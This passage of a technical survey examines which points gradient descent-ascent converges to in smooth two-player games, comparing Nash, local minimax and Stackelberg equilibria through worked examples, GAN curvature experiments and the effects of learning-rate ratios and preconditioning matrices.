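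In the familiar example, P = −0.25, Q = −1 and R = 0.6, so the Schur complement is −0.25 + 0.36 = 0.11. When player 2 replies with y = 0.6x, player 1's cost is 0.055x², which is lowest at x = 0. The origin is therefore a strict local minimax point, although x = 0 is player 1's worst choice if y stays at zero.

Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff (2019), in *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games*, developed a similar concept at the same time, and theirs also covers games that are not zero-sum. Player 1, the leader, has cost f₁, and player 2, the follower, has cost f₂. Near the point in question, let r(x₁) be the follower's reply, at which f₂ is flat in x₂ and curves strictly upward. The leader then faces the cost

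g(x₁) = f₁(x₁, r(x₁)).

The pair (x₁, x₂) is a differential Stackelberg equilibrium if x₂ = r(x₁) and, at x₁, g has zero gradient and a positive definite matrix of second derivatives. In a zero-sum game, these equilibria are the strict local minimax points.

### When the second player learns much faster

Jin and colleagues connect their definition to GDA by speeding up player 2. Let τ be the learning-rate ratio, player 2's step size divided by player 1's, and let both step sizes be tiny, so that learning follows the flow. They prove two things for any twice-differentiable f:

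- Every strict local minimax point attracts learning once τ is large enough.
- A critical point that attracts learning for arbitrarily large τ is either a strict local minimax point or a point where Q is singular.

When τ is large, player 2 settles on a reply before player 1 has moved noticeably. If Q is invertible and player 2's speed is set to 1, then as τ grows, some eigenvalues of the game Jacobian approach those of −Q, and the rest approach the eigenvalues of the Schur complement divided by τ. For large τ, all the eigenvalues of the Jacobian have positive real part exactly when the point passes the second-order test.

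The exception for singular Q does occur, for example with f = x²/2 + xy + y⁴. At equal rates, the game Jacobian at the origin has rows (1, 1) and (−1, 0). Its trace and determinant are both 1, so the origin attracts, and it also does so for every other τ. But the origin is not a local minimax point, because if x stays at zero, f is y⁴, and player 2 can raise it by moving in either direction. Second derivatives at the origin cannot show this because the second derivative of y⁴ is zero there.

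Jin and colleagues show that the stable limit points of GDA are exactly the local minimax points, up to degenerate ones, but only in the limit of large τ. That is a strong condition, although their abstract says the result holds "under mild conditions". They illustrate the definition of local minimax with f = −x² + 5xy − y². The Schur complement at the origin is −2 + 25/2 = 10.5, so the origin is a strict local minimax point. With equal rates (τ = 1), the game Jacobian has rows (−2, 5) and (−5, 2) and eigenvalues ±i√21. The players circle the origin under the flow and spiral away from it with finite steps. The origin attracts for any τ above 1 in this game, but Jin and colleagues show that for each fixed ratio some other game has a strict local minimax point that does not attract.

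### Which attractors solve a sequential game at equal rates

The theorem does not cover players who learn equally fast. For two players with one variable each, the earlier conditions for an attractor settle the matter. In a zero-sum game, they require at least one player's own cost to curve upward. Suppose that this is player 2, so that −Q is positive. The determinant of the game Jacobian, which must also be positive, is

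−PQ + R² = −Q × (P − R²/Q),

so the Schur complement in brackets is positive too. If player 1's cost is the one that curves upward, the same argument works with the roles exchanged. Every non-Nash attractor in such a game therefore solves, at least locally, the sequential game in which the badly placed player (the one who could gain by moving alone) leads and the other replies.

Fiez and colleagues prove this for scalar games and suspect that it extends to any number of variables when player 2 is at a strict optimum. When they generated matrices at random, they found it "quite difficult" to produce an attractor where player 2 was at a strict optimum but the Schur complement was not positive definite. The determinant argument confirms the conjecture when player 1 has one variable and player 2 has many, because the Schur complement is then a single number. If player 1 has several variables,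 the argument is not enough, because a positive determinant still allows an even number of negative eigenvalues.

They also show that player 2 needs at least one variable for each independent direction in which player 1 could gain, because each direction requires an independent reply. With three variables, player 2 can block gains in at most three such directions.

Their illustration is a zero-sum game that is not quadratic:

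f = −e^(−0.01(x² + y²)) × [(0.15x² + y)² + (0.25y² + x)²].

Player 1 tries to minimize f and player 2 tries to maximize it. In simulations from several starting points, gradient play ends at two non-Nash attractors, both of which are differential Stackelberg equilibria. By hand calculation, one such point lies near (−2.5, −2.3). The curvature of f in player 1's own variable there is about −2.0, so player 1 could gain by moving alone. When player 2's reply is included, the curvature is about +1.8, so a small move by player 1 would no longer help.

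### The wrong leader, or no leader

In a scalar game, then, there is always some order of play that makes sense of a non-Nash attractor. But the task already has an order, and it may be the opposite one. Consider

f = x²/2 + y²/8 + 0.6xy,

which is the familiar example with the roles exchanged. The origin attracts as before, but now player 2 is badly placed, since with x = 0 it can raise f to 0.125 by moving to y = 1. If player 2 leads, player 1 replies with x = −0.6y, and f becomes −0.055y². Player 2 then does best to stay at zero, so the origin solves the game in which player 2 leads.

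That does not help someone who posed the task as min over x of max over y. If x were a classifier and y an attack on it, training would have converged to an attack that is not even locally the most damaging, so the measured loss would understate the damage an attacker could do. GDA with equal learning rates cannot favour the intended order, because it applies the same kind of update to both players.

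In the Gaussian zero-sum games of the previous section, about 35% of the attractors were non-Nash. By symmetry, player 1 is badly placed at half of these and player 2 at the other half. If the task names player 1 as leader, the sequential interpretation therefore accounts only for the first half. The rest, about 18% of all attractors, solve the game in which player 2 leads.

With more variables, both kinds of failure can occur at one point. An example is the four-variable game built earlier,

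F = f(x, y) − f(u, v),

where f is the familiar example, player 1 chooses x and v, and player 2 chooses y and u. The origin attracts, although both players are badly placed there. If player 1 leads, a solution requires player 2 to be at a local maximum of F, but player 2 can raise F through u. If player 2 leads, a solution requires player 1 to be at a local minimum, but player 1 can lower F through x. The origin is neither a Nash equilibrium nor a local solution in either order.

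Jin and colleagues construct a game of this kind for every fixed learning-rate ratio. This is compatible with their theorem because each game loses the property at larger ratios. In the game above, the origin stops attracting once player 2's steps are more than four times as large as player 1's.

In games with many variables, attracting points that solve the game in neither order can easily outnumber those that solve it in at least one. Suppose we combine ten independent games from the Gaussian sample, each with an attracting origin. The combined origin is a Nash equilibrium with probability about 1%. It is a strict local minimax point with player 1 as leader in about 15% of cases, and it solves the game in at least one of the two orders in about 28%. In the remaining 72%, it solves the game in neither. These percentages show that the result for scalar games can't be relied on to hold for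 larger ones, but they don't predict the rates in GANs.

### Games that are not zero-sum

Many adversarial training methods add terms to one player's cost, so the game is no longer exactly zero-sum. The link between attractors and sequential solutions then weakens, even with one variable each. By the chain rule, the leader's slope is

∇g = ∇₁f₁ + (Dr)ᵀ∇₂f₁,

where Dr is the derivative of the follower's reply. In a zero-sum game ∇₂f₁ = −∇₂f₂, which is zero when the follower has replied optimally. The leader's slope is then its ordinary one, so every differential Stackelberg equilibrium is a critical point of gradient play. In other games the extra term usually remains.

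The order of play changes the outcome in a textbook market where two firms choose outputs x₁ and x₂, sell at the price 1 − x₁ − x₂ and have no production costs. In the Nash equilibrium, each firm produces 1/3 and earns 1/9. If firm 1 commits first, it produces 1/2, firm 2 replies with 1/4, and they earn 1/8 and 1/16. Fiez and colleagues cite a general result that the leader does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium if the follower always has a unique best reply. But gradient play moves away from the outputs 1/2 and 1/4, where firm 1's ordinary slope is 0.25 rather than zero, and converges to the Nash equilibrium.

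A non-Nash attractor can also fail to be a Stackelberg equilibrium. Keep player 2's cost from the familiar example, x²/8 + y²/2 − 0.6xy, and change player 1's to

f₁ = −x²/8 − y² + 0.6xy.

Only the y² term in player 1's cost has changed, from −y²/2 to −y². Player 1 cannot affect this term directly, so both players' slopes and every learning path stay the same, and the origin is still an attractor. But after the reply y = 0.6x, player 1's cost is now −x²/8, so player 1 would gain as leader by moving away from the origin. Player 2 cannot lead either, because player 1's cost has no minimum in x. Two games with identical learning paths can therefore differ in whether the attractor they share solves a sequential game. Fiez and colleagues warn that, outside zero-sum games, even a leader that follows ∇g can converge to a point that is not a Stackelberg equilibrium.

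### Degenerate points and distant replies

In *Optimality and Stability in Non-Convex Smooth Games*, Zhang, Poupart and Yu (2022) accept that the sequential view is an advance but write that a satisfying definition of local optimality is "still under debate". Their main objections concern points where Q is singular.

GDA can fail to converge to a valid solution. Take f = −x² + xy. If player 1 moves from zero to x, player 2 can reply with y = x to bring f back to zero, or go further in the same direction to make it positive. The origin is therefore both a local and a global minimax point. But player 2's cost has no curvature, so the trace of the game Jacobian is −2 for every learning-rate ratio, and the origin always repels GDA. Zhang and colleagues prove that adding momentum or letting the players update in turn does not help. The extragradient method, in which each player takes a trial step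 and then uses the gradient found there, can converge to the origin, but only if the step sizes are unequal and player 2's is not too small.

Second derivatives can also be misleading. For f = −x² + xy³, the only nonzero second derivative at the origin is player 1's own curvature, −2. The origin is still a local minimax point, because the reply y = ∛x cancels player 1's gain. But if player 1 moves by 0.001, player 2 has to move by 0.1, a hundred times as far, just to restore the old value.

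Quadratic games hide a further difficulty. Zhang and colleagues prove that in an unconstrained quadratic game, every local minimax point is also a global one. Most examples that can be checked by hand are quadratic, so they make the local concept look better than it is. Jin and colleagues themselves give a function that behaves differently:

f = 0.2xy − cos y, with x between −1 and 1 and y between −2π and 2π.

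The global minimax points are (0, π) and (0, −π), where f = 1. If player 1 moves x above zero, player 2 does best near y = π, and if x goes below zero, near y = −π. Either way, f rises above 1. But neither point is critical. At (0, π), player 1's slope is about 0.63, so gradient play lowers x.

If x stops at the edge of its interval, the players settle at about (−1, 2.94), where f = 0.39. That value is better for player 1 than the value at the true solution, but a player 2 who searched the whole interval would switch to y ≈ −3.34 and raise f to 1.65. The sequential game that motivates the argument allows this switch, while the definition of a local minimax point covers only nearby replies. A GDA run that reaches a local minimax point may therefore still leave player 1 with a poor solution of the original task.

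Local minimax points may also fail to exist. One of Jin and colleagues' examples is f = y² − 2xy with x and y both between −1 and 1. They raise the same problem against local Nash equilibria, where it is more severe.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the field may need solution concepts beyond both Nash and Stackelberg equilibria. They propose "local robust points", at which each player guards against small, unknown changes in the other's strategy. These points include all local minimax points, and their definition does not require an order of play.

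Other researchers have kept the sequential goal and changed the algorithm. In 2023, Chae and colleagues asked whether any method that uses only function values and gradients converges exclusively to local minimax points. In *Beyond Second-Order Stationarity*, Hu and Simchi-Levi (2026) give a partial answer that covers only "calm" points, where the reply player 2 needs is at most a fixed multiple of player 1's move. The origin is calm for −x² + xy but not for −x² + xy³.

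Their algorithm adds a search to each gradient step. Player 2 tries a random nearby value of y and adopts it if it raises f by more than a margin that shrinks with the gradients. This search can find the higher values of f that player 2 misses at the origin when f = x²/2 + xy + y⁴. The method converges with probability one to a calm local minimax point if at least one such point exists, f has bounded second derivatives, and the full matrix of second derivatives is invertible at every critical point.

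### Whether the second player really gets to reply

Mazumdar, Jordan and Sastry call non-Nash attractors artefacts of the gradient dynamics. They agree with Jin and colleagues that, in the familiar example, player 1 gains by leaving the origin if y stays at 0 and loses if player 2 replies in full. The two groups disagree about which comparison should determine whether the origin is a solution.

The formulation of the task favours assuming that the second player responds optimally to the first player's choice. *A Scenario Approach to the Robustness of Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Problems* (2025) describes adversarial training as a sequential game and takes the global minimax point as its solution. This makes sense for a deployed classifier, since an attacker can study it before choosing an input. It also makes sense for a GAN if the aim is a generator whose images no discriminator could tell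 from real ones.

Training follows the sequential game closely if player 2, the inner player, takes many gradient steps before each step of the outer player. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that practitioners often avoid this because, with T inner steps, each outer update requires T + 1 gradient steps. They use simultaneous GDA instead, in which both players update at the same time.

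A partial reply by player 2 can be enough to remove player 1's gain from deviating. In the familiar example, the gain from moving to x = 1 disappears once y reaches about 0.27, less than half of the best reply. If player 1 stays at 1 and player 2 takes gradient steps of size 0.1, y reaches that value in six steps. Player 1 profits from the deviation if the game ends before then and loses if it continues much longer.

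The outcome also depends on what player 2 can observe. Suppose again that both numbers lie between −1 and 1, and that player 1 tosses a coin to choose between x = 1 and x = −1. If player 2 knows about the coin but must choose y before seeing how it lands, the interaction term averages to zero. Player 2's best choice is then y = 0, and f is −0.125, which is better for player 1 than the 0 at the origin. These strategies form a mixed-strategy Nash equilibrium. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the order of play stops mattering when players may randomise in this way, and they restrict their argument to players who each commit to a single strategy. If player 2 sees the result of the toss first, it can reply to x = 1 with y = 0.6 and to x = −1 with y = −0.6. Either way f is 0.055, and player 1 would have done better to stay at the origin.

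## What trained generative adversarial networks converge to

Much of the dispute about whether learners should reach a Nash equilibrium concerns GANs. In a GAN, the generator G turns random numbers Z into images, and the discriminator D gives each image a score. In the original version, the score is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the image is real. The two networks play a zero-sum game with the payoff

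V = E[log D(X)] + E[log(1 − D(G(Z)))],

where X is a real image and E stands for the average. The discriminator learns to raise V and the generator to lower it.

GANs became the main test of these ideas because both players are neural networks that learn by gradient steps, and because researchers can examine the game Jacobian J after training. J is too large to store when the networks have millions of weights, but automatic differentiation can multiply it by any vector with about as much computation as a few gradients. These products are enough to find the largest eigenvalues. Applying the same method to the diagonal blocks of J gives the curvature of each network's loss with respect to its own weights.

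### Whether a GAN has a Nash equilibrium

If some setting of the generator reproduces the data distribution exactly, a Nash equilibrium exists. At this equilibrium the discriminator gives every image the same score, so the generator can't gain by changing, and neither can the discriminator, because real and generated images have the same distribution. Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020), in *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria*, prove this for several kinds of GAN but consider it of little practical interest. With a finite training set, such a generator would only reproduce the training images, and the regularisation in successful GANs prevents that.

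When no generator can match the data, there may be no Nash equilibrium. One published example, a Wasserstein GAN with one-dimensional data, can be worked by hand. The discriminator D may output any number, but its slope must stay between −1 and 1, and the payoff is V = E[D(X)] − E[D(G(Z))]. The data X is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The generator outputs G(Z) = wZ + u, where Z is a standard Gaussian and w lies between −1 and 1, so the standard deviation of its output is at most 1, too small to match the data.

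The closest match is w = 1 and u = 0. Real data then lie further from zero than generated data, and the best discriminator is D(x) = |x|. The generator can then gain by shifting its whole output away from zero. Raising u from 0 to 1 raises the average of |Z + u| from 0.80 to 1.17, which lowers V by 0.37. Every other generator can also gain by shifting its output, because the best discriminator is always the distance from some point, and the generator can always move further from that point.

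The result reverses if the data have standard deviation 0.5 and w must be at least 1. The best discriminator against w = 1 and u = 0 is then −|x|, which rewards outputs close to zero, and the generator cannot move its outputs any closer to zero. This is a Nash equilibrium, although the generator still fails to match the data. A poor match therefore does not rule out an equilibrium, but the answer to the question in the published paper's title, *Do GANs always have Nash equilibria?*, is still no.

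An approximate equilibrium can exist if the generator is large enough. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes how a small mixture of generators can approximately fool every discriminator in a suitable class, and how a single larger network can reproduce the mixture by using part of its random input to choose which generator to imitate. Training is not guaranteed to find this equilibrium.

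### Curvature and rotation after training

Berard, Gidel and colleagues (2019) examined trained networks directly in *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks*. They trained two kinds of GAN on each of three datasets: 10,000 numbers from a mixture of two Gaussians, the handwritten digits of MNIST, and the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10. The first kind was a non-saturating GAN, in which the generator lowers −E[log D(G(Z))] instead of V, so the game is not exactly zero-sum. The second was a Wasserstein GAN with a penalty that limits the discriminator's slope.

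They first checked that the players' own gradients were small at the end point, which they chose for its good performance. To detect rotation, they drew a straight line from the initial weights through the final ones and measured the cosine of the angle between this line and the vector of gradients. The cosine changes sign at the end point if the players head straight for it, whereas if they circle it, the cosine is near zero far away and has a bump close to the end point. All the GANs showed such a bump, and J had eigenvalues with large imaginary parts. The rotation seen in two-variable games therefore also occurs in realistic networks.

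They then computed the largest-magnitude eigenvalues of each network's own second-derivative matrix. In all six combinations, the generator was at a saddle of its own loss. The discriminator was also at a saddle of its own loss in the non-saturating GAN on CIFAR-10. The samples were still good. The Inception score, an automatic measure of image quality and variety, was 8.97 and 9.46 for the two GANs on MNIST, compared with 9.9 for real digits. On CIFAR-10 the scores were 7.33 and 7.65.

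Berard and colleagues use a small game to illustrate how a generator can converge to a saddle point of its own loss. The generator controls two parameters and the discriminator controls one. At the critical point, the generator's own curvatures are −1 and 2, but the eigenvalues of J, about 0.18 and 0.41 ± 3.3i, all have positive real parts, so the point attracts. When the generator moves downhill, the discriminator's response rotates the saddle until the same direction leads uphill. A ball can stay on a rotating saddle for the same reason, and physicists trap ions this way.

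The evidence that these points are not Nash equilibria is stronger than the evidence that they are attractors. One clearly negative eigenvalue in a player's own block is enough to rule out a local Nash equilibrium. At an attractor, every eigenvalue of J must have positive real part, and the largest few eigenvalues are not enough to show this. For the Wasserstein GAN on the Gaussian mixture, some of the computed eigenvalues had negative real parts. One CIFAR-10 run with the Adam optimiser also ended at an unstable point.

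The main results come from runs of the extragradient method and a version of it based on Adam, not from gradient play. With plain gradient steps on the Gaussian mixture, the players did not converge. The experiments therefore show where successful GAN training can end, but do not measure how often gradient play reaches a non-Nash attractor.

### Small GANs on Gaussian mixtures

Fiez and colleagues trained two small GANs to imitate mixtures of Gaussians in the plane. They trained each GAN once with simultaneous gradient updates and once with a rule in which the generator's update accounts for the discriminator's response, using Adam in both cases. They computed the six smallest and six largest real eigenvalues of J, of each player's own block, and of the Schur complement, which determines whether a point solves the game in which the generator moves first.

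| Data | Simultaneous updates | Generator anticipates the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Four Gaussians in a diamond | Non-Nash | Non-Nash |
| Eight Gaussians on a circle | Apparently Nash | Non-Nash |

One of the two ordinary runs, and three of the four runs overall, ended at an apparent non-Nash attractor. In both diamond runs, the samples were close to the true distribution. On the circle, the simultaneous updates cycled and gave poor samples until the learning rates had decayed. The anticipating rule quickly reached a non-Nash point with a nearly correct distribution. Fiez and colleagues also trained a GAN on MNIST with the anticipating rule and got realistic digits, but they show no eigenvalues for that run.

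In the diamond run with simultaneous updates, the generator's own eigenvalues were nearly zero, so their signs are hard to interpret. With the paper's layer sizes, the generator has about 1,700 weights and the discriminator has 129, so the generator can move in more than 1,500 independent directions without changing the discriminator's gradient, to first order. In those directions, the Schur complement equals the generator's own curvature. The Schur complement's smallest eigenvalues must therefore also be close to zero or negative, so the conclusion that the point solves the sequential game depends on the signs of very small numbers.

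Near-zero curvature is what one should expect close to a true Nash equilibrium of a GAN. If the discriminator gives every image the same score, the generator's cost does not depend on its weights at all. A one-number version of another example by Fiez and colleagues makes this concrete. The data have variance 1, the generator outputs xZ, and the discriminator scores an output s as ys². The payoff is

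f = y(1 − x²),

which the generator lowers and the discriminator raises. As in the original example, the discriminator also pays a small cost for large y. The points x = 1 and x = −1 with y = 0 are both Nash equilibria.

The generator's own curvature in this game is −2y. As the players spiral in towards x = 1, y keeps changing sign, and so does the curvature. Someone who stopped training at y = 0.01 would measure a curvature of −0.02 and might report a non-Nash point, although the players were converging to a Nash equilibrium. An eigenvalue of −0.02 therefore means little unless we know how close the players are to a critical point.

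Mazumdar, Jordan and Sastry report a small GAN experiment that seems to support seeking Nash equilibria. Both networks had four hidden layers of 16 units, and the data came from eight narrow Gaussians on a circle. From one starting point, ordinary GDA soon led to mode collapse, in which the generator produces only a few of the kinds of example in the data. Their corrected method, whose only attractors are local Nash equilibria, recovered all eight Gaussians.

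The paper's appendix adds two more starting points. Both methods succeeded from one of them. From the other, GDA found five of the eight Gaussians, while the corrected method found all eight. Judging from plots of the samples, the corrected method therefore succeeded from all three starting points and GDA from only one. The researchers report no eigenvalues for these runs, so the collapsed generators may have been at non-Nash points, at poor Nash equilibria, or still moving. Both methods also used RMSProp, an optimiser that rescales the steps, so the guarantee about attractors did not strictly apply.

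### Freezing the discriminator

A more direct test is to freeze one network and check whether further training lowers the other's loss. Farnia and Ozdaglar trained three kinds of GAN on MNIST and on CelebA, a set of face photographs, for 200,000 generator steps. They then froze the discriminator and trained the generator for another 10,000 steps. If the networks had been at a local Nash equilibrium, small changes to the generator should not have lowered its loss. In all six runs the loss fell rapidly from the start, and the generated images lost all their quality.

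The changes to the generator raised its scores without making the images more realistic. In a GAN, a deviation that improves the generator's objective can therefore be harmful from the engineer's point of view. Continued training of the discriminator prevents such deviations.

The frozen-discriminator test shows that the trained pair was not at a Nash equilibrium, but not that it was at a critical point. In the game f = y(1 − x²), suppose training stops at x = 1 and y = 0.01. With the discriminator frozen there, the generator can lower f without limit by raising x, even though the point x = 1, y = 0, only 0.01 away, is a Nash equilibrium. The test would give the same result for a GAN on its way to a Nash equilibrium as for one that had settled at a non-Nash attractor.

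Farnia and Ozdaglar repeated the test with a discriminator that could make a limited reply. The generator now lowered

max over D′ of V(G, D′) − (λ/2)‖D′ − D‖²,

where D is the trained discriminator and the penalty keeps the reply D′ close to it. They call a Nash equilibrium of the game with this payoff a proximal equilibrium. When λ is zero, the discriminator replies freely, and as λ grows without limit, the definition approaches an ordinary Nash equilibrium. With λ = 0.1 and 50 optimisation steps for each reply, the loss changed only slightly and the images kept their quality.

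The familiar game f = −x²/8 − y²/2 + 0.6xy shows how much of a reply is needed. If player 2 starts at y = 0 and pays (λ/2)y² to move, the best reply to x leaves player 1 with the cost

(−1/8 + 0.18/(1 + λ))x².

The origin is therefore a proximal equilibrium for λ up to 0.44. For larger λ, player 2's response is too weak to stop player 1 from gaining by moving away from the origin. The GAN results fit this pattern, since the generator gains by deviating when the discriminator is held fixed but gains almost nothing when the discriminator can adjust slightly.

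### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Most of the more recent GAN papers measure something other than profitable deviations. *UCD* (2025) estimates the "extent of Nash equilibrium" in GANs that generate images of a requested class. *UCD* argues that the discriminator should work as a classifier near an equilibrium, giving a real image a higher score with its correct label than with a wrong one. In a state-of-the-art GAN, the discriminator ranked the correct label in its top three only 10% of the time and in its top ten 20% of the time.

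This suggests that real and generated images still differed considerably. But the classifier test relies on the assumption that the generator matches the data at equilibrium. The Wasserstein example with the overly wide generator has a Nash equilibrium where the generator does not match the data, so low accuracy alone does not show that either network could gain by deviating.

*Limited-Memory LRSGA* (2025) estimates the eigenvalues of the joint dynamics from a simplified, lower-dimensional representation of training. These estimates don't separate the two players' own curvatures, so they can't distinguish a Nash equilibrium from a non-Nash attractor. Small gradients can't distinguish them either, as *A Low-Rank Symplectic Gradient Adjustment Method for Computing Nash Equilibria* (2025) notes for a game with three critical points, one of which is non-Nash.

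Other recent results concern small models. *Self-Distilling Generative Adversarial Networks* (2026) proves local convergence to a Nash equilibrium in the Dirac-GAN, where the generator and discriminator have one parameter each, when training penalizes the generator's parameter for departing from its running average. In the model of *Solvable High-Dimensional GAN Dynamics under Structured and Mismatched Second Moments* (2026), the rest points of learning form a continuous surface that includes both perfect recovery of the data's structure and total failure, so reaching a rest point in this model does not indicate how good the samples are. The paper gives an exact test of whether a point on the surface attracts learning trajectories that start outside the surface.

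None of these papers repeats the measurements of Berard and colleagues on a current network, which would take a lot of computation. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) explains that finding even the largest eigenvalue requires many products with the second-derivative matrix. It proposes a measure for large language models that takes less computation, but this measure tracks the largest curvature, and a large positive eigenvalue does not show whether another eigenvalue is negative.

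### What a negative eigenvalue can mean

The older experiments show that good samples do not require a Nash equilibrium. Farnia and Ozdaglar's generators produced good images even though they could still have improved their objective substantially when training stopped. The results of Berard and colleagues and of Fiez and colleagues also support this conclusion. It is much less certain that these networks had converged to non-Nash attractors, because a negative curvature estimate can have several causes.

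Noise makes estimates of the smallest eigenvalue, which is the lowest curvature in any direction, too low on average. Researchers usually estimate curvature from a sample of the data, and a search for the lowest value tends to pick directions in which the errors happen to be negative. Suppose a network has a million weights and each entry of its second-derivative matrix has an independent error with standard deviation 0.001. A completely flat loss would then appear to have eigenvalues from about −2 to 2. Real errors are not independent, but the example shows how small errors can add up. Berard and colleagues computed their eigenvalues on a subset of the data, although their Gaussian-mixture runs used all 10,000 points in every training step.

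Stopping early can have the same effect. Networks trained on a single loss often finish with some slightly negative eigenvalues, although no opponent holds them in place. If the generator's slope along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ is g, a move of length t changes its cost by about

gt + λt²/2.

For small moves the first term dominates. The generator can then gain because training is unfinished, whatever the sign of λ.

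To establish that a point is a non-Nash attractor, researchers would have to confirm the negative eigenvalue on fresh data and show that the gradient is negligible compared with the curvature. They would then have to move the generator along the corresponding eigenvector with the discriminator frozen, check that the generator's loss falls, and restart joint training to see whether the networks return. Berard and colleagues measured the curvature, and Farnia and Ozdaglar measured the gain from deviating, but on different networks.

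## How the learning rule changes which points attract

Most of the GANs in these experiments used Adam, RMSProp or the extragradient method rather than plain gradient play. A critical point that attracts learning under one rule may repel it under another. Whether a point is a Nash equilibrium depends only on the players' cost functions, so changing the learning rule can create or remove either kind of mismatch: an attracting point that is not a Nash equilibrium, or a Nash equilibrium that does not attract.

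### Unequal learning rates

The simplest change is to let one player take larger steps than the other. If player 2's steps are τ times as large as player 1's, every entry in player 2's row of the game Jacobian J gains a factor τ. For the familiar game f = −x²/8 − y²/2 + 0.6xy, the rows become

(−0.25, 0.6) and (−0.6τ, τ).

The determinant is 0.11τ, which is always positive, so the origin attracts exactly when the trace, τ − 0.25, is positive, which means τ > 1/4. With the roles exchanged, f = x²/2 + y²/8 + 0.6xy, the trace is 1 − 0.25τ and the origin attracts exactly when τ < 4. In both games, the origin attracts only if the other player learns more than a quarter as fast as the badly placed player.

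The same calculation works for any two players with one variable each. The determinant keeps its sign at every ratio τ, so no ratio can make a Nash saddle attract. The trace is a + τd, where a and d are the players' curvatures in their own variables. If both are positive, the trace is positive at every ratio, and if their signs differ, it changes sign at τ = |a/d|. Every non-Nash attractor in these games therefore stops attracting at some ratio, as Chasnov and colleagues prove.

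They also prove a converse, that if the determinant is positive and one player's cost curves upward, some learning-rate ratio τ turns a repelling non-Nash point into an attractor. For example, the origin of f = −x²/2 − y²/8 + 0.6xy repels at equal rates but attracts once τ exceeds 4.

In two-player zero-sum games, differential Nash equilibria attract at every ratio τ, however many variables the players have. Let Λ be the diagonal matrix with entries 1 for player 1's variables and τ for player 2's. The matrix ΛJ has the same eigenvalues as Λ^(1/2)JΛ^(1/2), whose symmetric part is Λ^(1/2)SΛ^(1/2). At a differential Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game, S is positive definite, so Λ^(1/2)SΛ^(1/2) is too, and every eigenvalue of ΛJ therefore has positive real part.

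In a potential game, unequal learning rates do not change the number of negative eigenvalues, so they cannot turn an attractor into a saddle or the reverse. Chasnov and colleagues write that Nash equilibria of potential games are in general not robust to the learning rates, but this can't be true of attracting ones.

In other games, an attracting Nash equilibrium can lose its stability. Chasnov, Ratliff and colleagues, in *Convergence Analysis of Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games*, give a three-player example in which J has rows

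(2, 9, 0), (0, 2, 6) and (9, 0, 12).

At equal learning rates, the eigenvalues are about 14.9 and 0.5 ± 6.0i, so the equilibrium attracts. If player 3 learns five times more slowly, the eigenvalues become about 6.7 and −0.2 ± 4.0i, and the equilibrium is a saddle of the dynamics.

Slowing player 3 further eventually restores stability. The equilibrium repels only when player 3 is slowed by a factor between about 2.2 and 16, according to the Routh–Hurwitz test, which checks the signs of the eigenvalues' real parts without computing the eigenvalues. The three players form a ring, and their cycling is most persistent when they adjust at similar speeds. Player 3's own curvature is six times that of the others, so slowing it by a factor of six makes the speeds equal.

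Learning rates also matter when every equilibrium keeps its stability, because they change which starting points lead to which equilibrium. In another of the paper's games, two players choose positions on a circle. Each has a preferred position but also wants to be far from the other. The game has two attracting Nash equilibria, and the players can reach either one from the same starting point, depending on who learns faster. With the paper's parameters, the players' costs are about −0.97 and −1.70 at one equilibrium and −0.32 and −1.29 at the other, so the choice of learning rates can leave both players worse off.

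### A finite ratio is enough for local minimax points

Jin and colleagues showed that, in the limit where player 2 learns infinitely faster, GDA's attractors are the strict local minimax points, up to degenerate cases. *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria* (2020) replaces the limit with a finite threshold for each critical point. At every learning-rate ratio τ above a point's threshold, the point attracts if it is a strict local minimax point and repels otherwise. In the first game above, the origin is a strict local minimax point with threshold 1/4. In the second, player 2 is badly placed at the origin, which repels once τ exceeds 4.

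The paper's abstract states this for all critical points, but the result requires player 2's second-derivative matrix to be invertible. In the earlier game f = x²/2 + xy + y⁴, the origin is not a local minimax point, but it attracts at every ratio.

No single threshold works for all games. If player 1's own curvature is −100 and player 2's is 1, the ratio must exceed 100, but calculating this requires the second derivatives at a point that learning has not yet reached. A large ratio also doesn't guarantee a Nash equilibrium. It removes the attractors where player 2 could gain by moving alone, but keeps those where player 1 could gain if player 2's reply didn't prevent it. A very small ratio has the same effect with the players' roles swapped.

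### Choosing a metric

Unequal learning rates are a special case of multiplying the joint update by a symmetric positive-definite matrix Q. The inverse of Q is a metric, a way of measuring distances between joint strategies. Mahesh and colleagues use such matrices to select one equilibrium over another. Multiplying ω by Q leaves every critical point in place because ω is zero there.

An attractor can lose its stability in this way exactly when vᵀSv is negative for some vector v of length one. The construction is to take Q = I + tvvᵀ, which gives QJ the trace

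tr J + t vᵀSv.

A large enough t makes the trace negative, so at least one eigenvalue has negative real part. In the earlier game, v = (1, 0) gives a trace of 0.75 − 0.25t, which is negative for t > 3. This matrix multiplies player 1's steps by 1 + t, so t = 3 corresponds to the earlier threshold τ = 1/4.

The method can also make a Nash equilibrium repel, even one that attracts at every learning-rate ratio. Let f₁ = x₁²/2 + 4x₁x₂ and f₂ = x₂²/2 − x₁x₂. The origin is a Nash equilibrium, and J has trace 2 and determinant 5. But S has an eigenvalue of −0.5 in the direction (1, −1), so the construction works for t > 4. With t = 6, Q has rows (4, −3) and (−3, 4), and QJ has trace −1. Each player must now include the slope of the other player's cost in its update, which self-interested players would have no reason to do.

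Mahesh and colleagues test the method on two games. In the first, a version of the stag hunt, two hunters each decide how far to commit to hunting a stag, which they can catch only together, or a hare, which either can catch alone. Both outcomes are attracting Nash equilibria, and both hunters do better at the stag equilibrium. Gradient play reached the stag equilibrium from 36 of 81 starts and the hare equilibrium from the other 45. With a matrix that varied across the strategy space, learning reached the stag equilibrium from all 81.

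The second game is a repeated prisoner's dilemma with two mirror-image equilibria. In each, one player cooperates more and the other earns more. Over 120 starts, gradient play split evenly between the two equilibria, while learning with the chosen matrices reached the selected one every time. Mahesh and colleagues prove that a rule treating both players alike cannot make one of two mirror-image equilibria attract and the other repel, so a designer has to decide which player gets the better role. The designer must also know both equilibria in advance. These experiments used the method to select between Nash equilibria, not to avoid non-Nash attractors.

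### Optimistic steps

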